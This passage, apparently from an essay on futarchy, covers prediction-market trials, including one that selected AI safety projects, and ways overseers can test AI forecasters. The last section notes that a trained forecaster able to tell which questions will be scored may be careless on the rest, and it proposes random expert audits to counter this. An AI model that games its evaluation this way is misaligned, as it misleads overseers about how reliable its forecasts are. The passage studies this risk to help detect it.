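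Markets have also been used to choose AI safety research. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* announces a plan to select projects for MARS, a training programme for new researchers. Traders on Manifold had about two weeks to assess nine proposals in three groups, and the proposal with the best forecast in each group won. Since research has no share price, the organisers averaged forecasts of several yes-or-no outcomes, including whether a write-up would reach a certain score from readers on the forum LessWrong. One reader worried that this would tempt people to chase votes. The organisers replied that they were using the score only to choose among a few ideas, and that they had included several measures so that no single one would have too much influence.

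Another reader asked whether the organizers would choose some projects at random, which would have let them score some rejected projects. They declined, relying on Hanson's argument that the bias is small when the market decides and well-informed people trade. They cancelled the markets on the six losing projects, so the trial can test whether three forecasts were accurate, but not whether the traders chose better projects than the mentors would have.

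| Trial | Decisions | Comparison group | Could anyone score the rejected options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa, 1996 | One nomination, not made by the market | None | No |
| MetaDAO, to early 2025 | 62 | None | No |
| Optimism, 2025 | Five grants from 22 projects | The Grants Council, disputed | Five of them, roughly |
| Uniswap, 2025 | One grant among four services | None | Only their forecasts without the grant |
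| MARS | Three projects from nine | None | No |

### What event forecasts leave out

Most tests of AI forecasters use questions about news events, which are easier to score. On such questions, the language model that Turtel and colleagues trained had an average penalty 19 per cent lower than if it had always forecast the events' overall frequency. So the model had skill at forecasting news events, but futarchy would give it a different task.

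A forecaster can predict events well by extending trends, without understanding what causes the events. Among the Optimism projects, earlier growth accounted for most of the grants' apparent effect, so a model that continued each project's trend might have forecast TVL well with no information about what a grant does. Even an AI that beat every human at forecasting events could have this weakness, and testing it on more questions about events wouldn't reveal the problem.

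Randomised experiments make a better test because researchers measure the outcomes of both options. A developer could collect medical and policy trials that finish after a model's training data ends, ask the model to forecast the result in each group, and score the predicted difference between the groups against the measured one. This would measure what a board needs to know, although an AI that predicts drug trials well may still be bad at predicting how radiologists react to new software.

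The group of 40 hospitals could also use its own decisions to test the forecaster, since the group already chooses at random at four hospitals a year. How long this takes depends on how much results vary between hospitals for unrelated reasons. If they typically vary by 0.04, the group needs about eight hospitals with the reader and eight without it before a true gap of 0.04 is twice its standard error, which would take four years. If results vary by 0.10, the group needs 50 of each, which would take 25 years.

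### Questions that settle too late

Some questions take too long to settle, however the trial is designed. A change in how schools teach reading may affect incomes thirty years later. Traders can sell their bets early, but Hanson concedes that markets may be at their weakest over long periods. Long-term movements in overall prices, such as stock market bubbles, are one of the main possible exceptions to markets' usual accuracy, and risk and delay discourage people from correcting them. He adds that no other institution consistently predicted the dotcom bubble either. Delay wouldn't discourage an AI forecaster in the same way, but its developer will have retired it long before a thirty-year score could be used to train it.

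Hanson responds by chaining definitions of welfare together. This year's measure gives some weight to welfare as the law will define it next year, next year's measure does the same for the year after, and so on. Suppose each measure puts 5 per cent of its weight on present conditions and 95 per cent on the following year's measure. An effect thirty years away then counts for about 21 per cent as much as the same effect today. But each year's representatives choose that year's weights. If a single legislature cut the 95 per cent to 50, everything after it would count for roughly half as much. Traders therefore have to forecast how much weight later voters will give the future, as well as the effects of reading lessons.

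Other effects arrive soon enough but are too small to measure reliably. Suppose a law raises national welfare by 0.001, and welfare varies by 0.02 from year to year for other reasons. Even a country that could switch the law on and off at random would need about 3,200 years with it and as many without it to measure the effect as precisely as in the hospital example. Hanson would judge small decisions by narrower measures, such as regional welfare for a stadium. Narrower measures let people check forecasts sooner, but somebody has to decide what to include in them. Traders can approve a general rule for stadiums because they expect it to help the nation on average. They don't check each stadium for effects outside the region, so whoever wrote the regional measure has to judge those effects.

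Disasters that would leave nobody to collect on a bet are even harder to forecast with a market. Hanson proposes including official estimates of the danger in the welfare measure, but this works only as well as those estimates. The policy in the earlier example would bring welfare of 0.70 if it went well but has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, while rejecting it would safely bring 0.65. If traders expect the agencies to put the danger at only 2 per cent, they will price the policy at about 0.69 and it will pass. A trader who knows that the danger is 10 per cent can't profit from knowing it, because her bet pays out according to the agencies' estimate. The market can therefore add information about the policy's other effects, but on the risk of disaster its prices reflect only what traders expect the agencies to estimate.

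### Settling without an outcome

Some researchers have designed markets that can pay forecasters without knowing the outcome. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes one by Srinivasan and others in which people report their forecasts one after another. The market has a fixed chance of ending after each report, so a 10 per cent chance gives ten reports on average. Earlier forecasters are then scored against the last forecast, which stands in for the truth.

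Scoring forecasters against the final report can reward honesty because later forecasters have seen the earlier reports and may know more. If forecasters have a common prior, meaning they would agree if they had the same information, each one's best guess at the final report is her own belief. Brown and McCormick conclude that such markets need a common prior to be truthful. Suppose instead that a forecaster puts the chance of harm from the scan reader at 70 per cent but expects the last forecaster, who trusts the manufacturer, to say 40 per cent whatever she reports. She then scores best by reporting 40 per cent. Copies of one AI model might come close to having a common prior, but they would also share the model's mistakes, and nothing from outside the market would correct them.

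Hossain and colleagues would settle on evidence instead. Their main example is the question of which of several AI models is best at a task. Traders bet on the answer and can submit test questions, each of which a model gets right or wrong. Once the market has collected a set number, it picks a winner at random, with better odds for models that more of the evidence supports. For two options with shares of support a and b, the odds in favour of the first are

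e^((a − b) ÷ τ) to 1,

where τ controls how random the result is. If 60 of 100 pieces of evidence support A and 40 support B, A wins 88 per cent of the time when τ is 0.1.

The randomness limits how much a trader can gain by hiding inconvenient evidence. Replacing one piece that supports B with one that supports A raises A's chance from 88 to 90 per cent. With τ at 1, the same change would raise A's chance by only about half a percentage point, but A would then win just 55 per cent of the time, so the bets would be settled almost at random. Collecting more evidence reduces each piece's influence without making the outcome more random.

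Hossain and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a trader can gain at most a small amount by misreporting a belief or holding back evidence. The proof assumes that each piece of evidence clearly supports or refutes an option and that traders already have the evidence, so it doesn't account for the cost of finding it. These assumptions suit tests of AI models better than they suit public policy. Fabricated or irrelevant submissions also have to be screened out. The proposal uses a language model for this, and traders who think the model is wrong can stake money on a challenge. A hospital that used such a market to check an AI forecaster would therefore rely partly on a second AI, but it would also get a collection of evidence that its doctors could read, which a price alone doesn't provide.

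### Forecasts that no one can check soon

An overseer can test a long-range forecaster before the outcome is known by checking whether its revisions are predictable. A forecaster that uses its information well shouldn't revise its estimates in a predictable direction, because it should already have allowed for any change it could foresee. Hanson argues that public opinion fails this test, because past trends in average opinion on questions such as the risk of a nuclear accident predict where it will go next. The hospital board could ask its forecaster every month about patient deaths in ten years' time. If the estimate with the scan reader rises nearly every month, the early estimates were probably too low. But the test catches only some bad forecasts, because a forecaster that always gives the same number passes even if that number is wrong.

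Asking about early consequences lets the board test part of a long-term forecast sooner. If the AI expects the scan-reading machine to make radiologists careless after two years, it should be able to predict what will change in the first six months, such as how long they spend on scans the machine has marked as clear. If that prediction is wrong, the AI's forecasts of later effects deserve less trust, though a correct early prediction doesn't guarantee that the later ones are right.

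Training also rewards accuracy only on questions that get scored. If the forecaster can tell which questions will settle within a year, it has no incentive to be careful with the others. To make scoring harder to predict, the board could choose a few long-range forecasts at random each year, pay specialists to investigate them thoroughly, and score the AI against their findings. Because those findings would stand in for the actual outcome, the AI would learn to predict what specialists conclude, including their mistakes, and could lose points for correct forecasts where they know less than it does.
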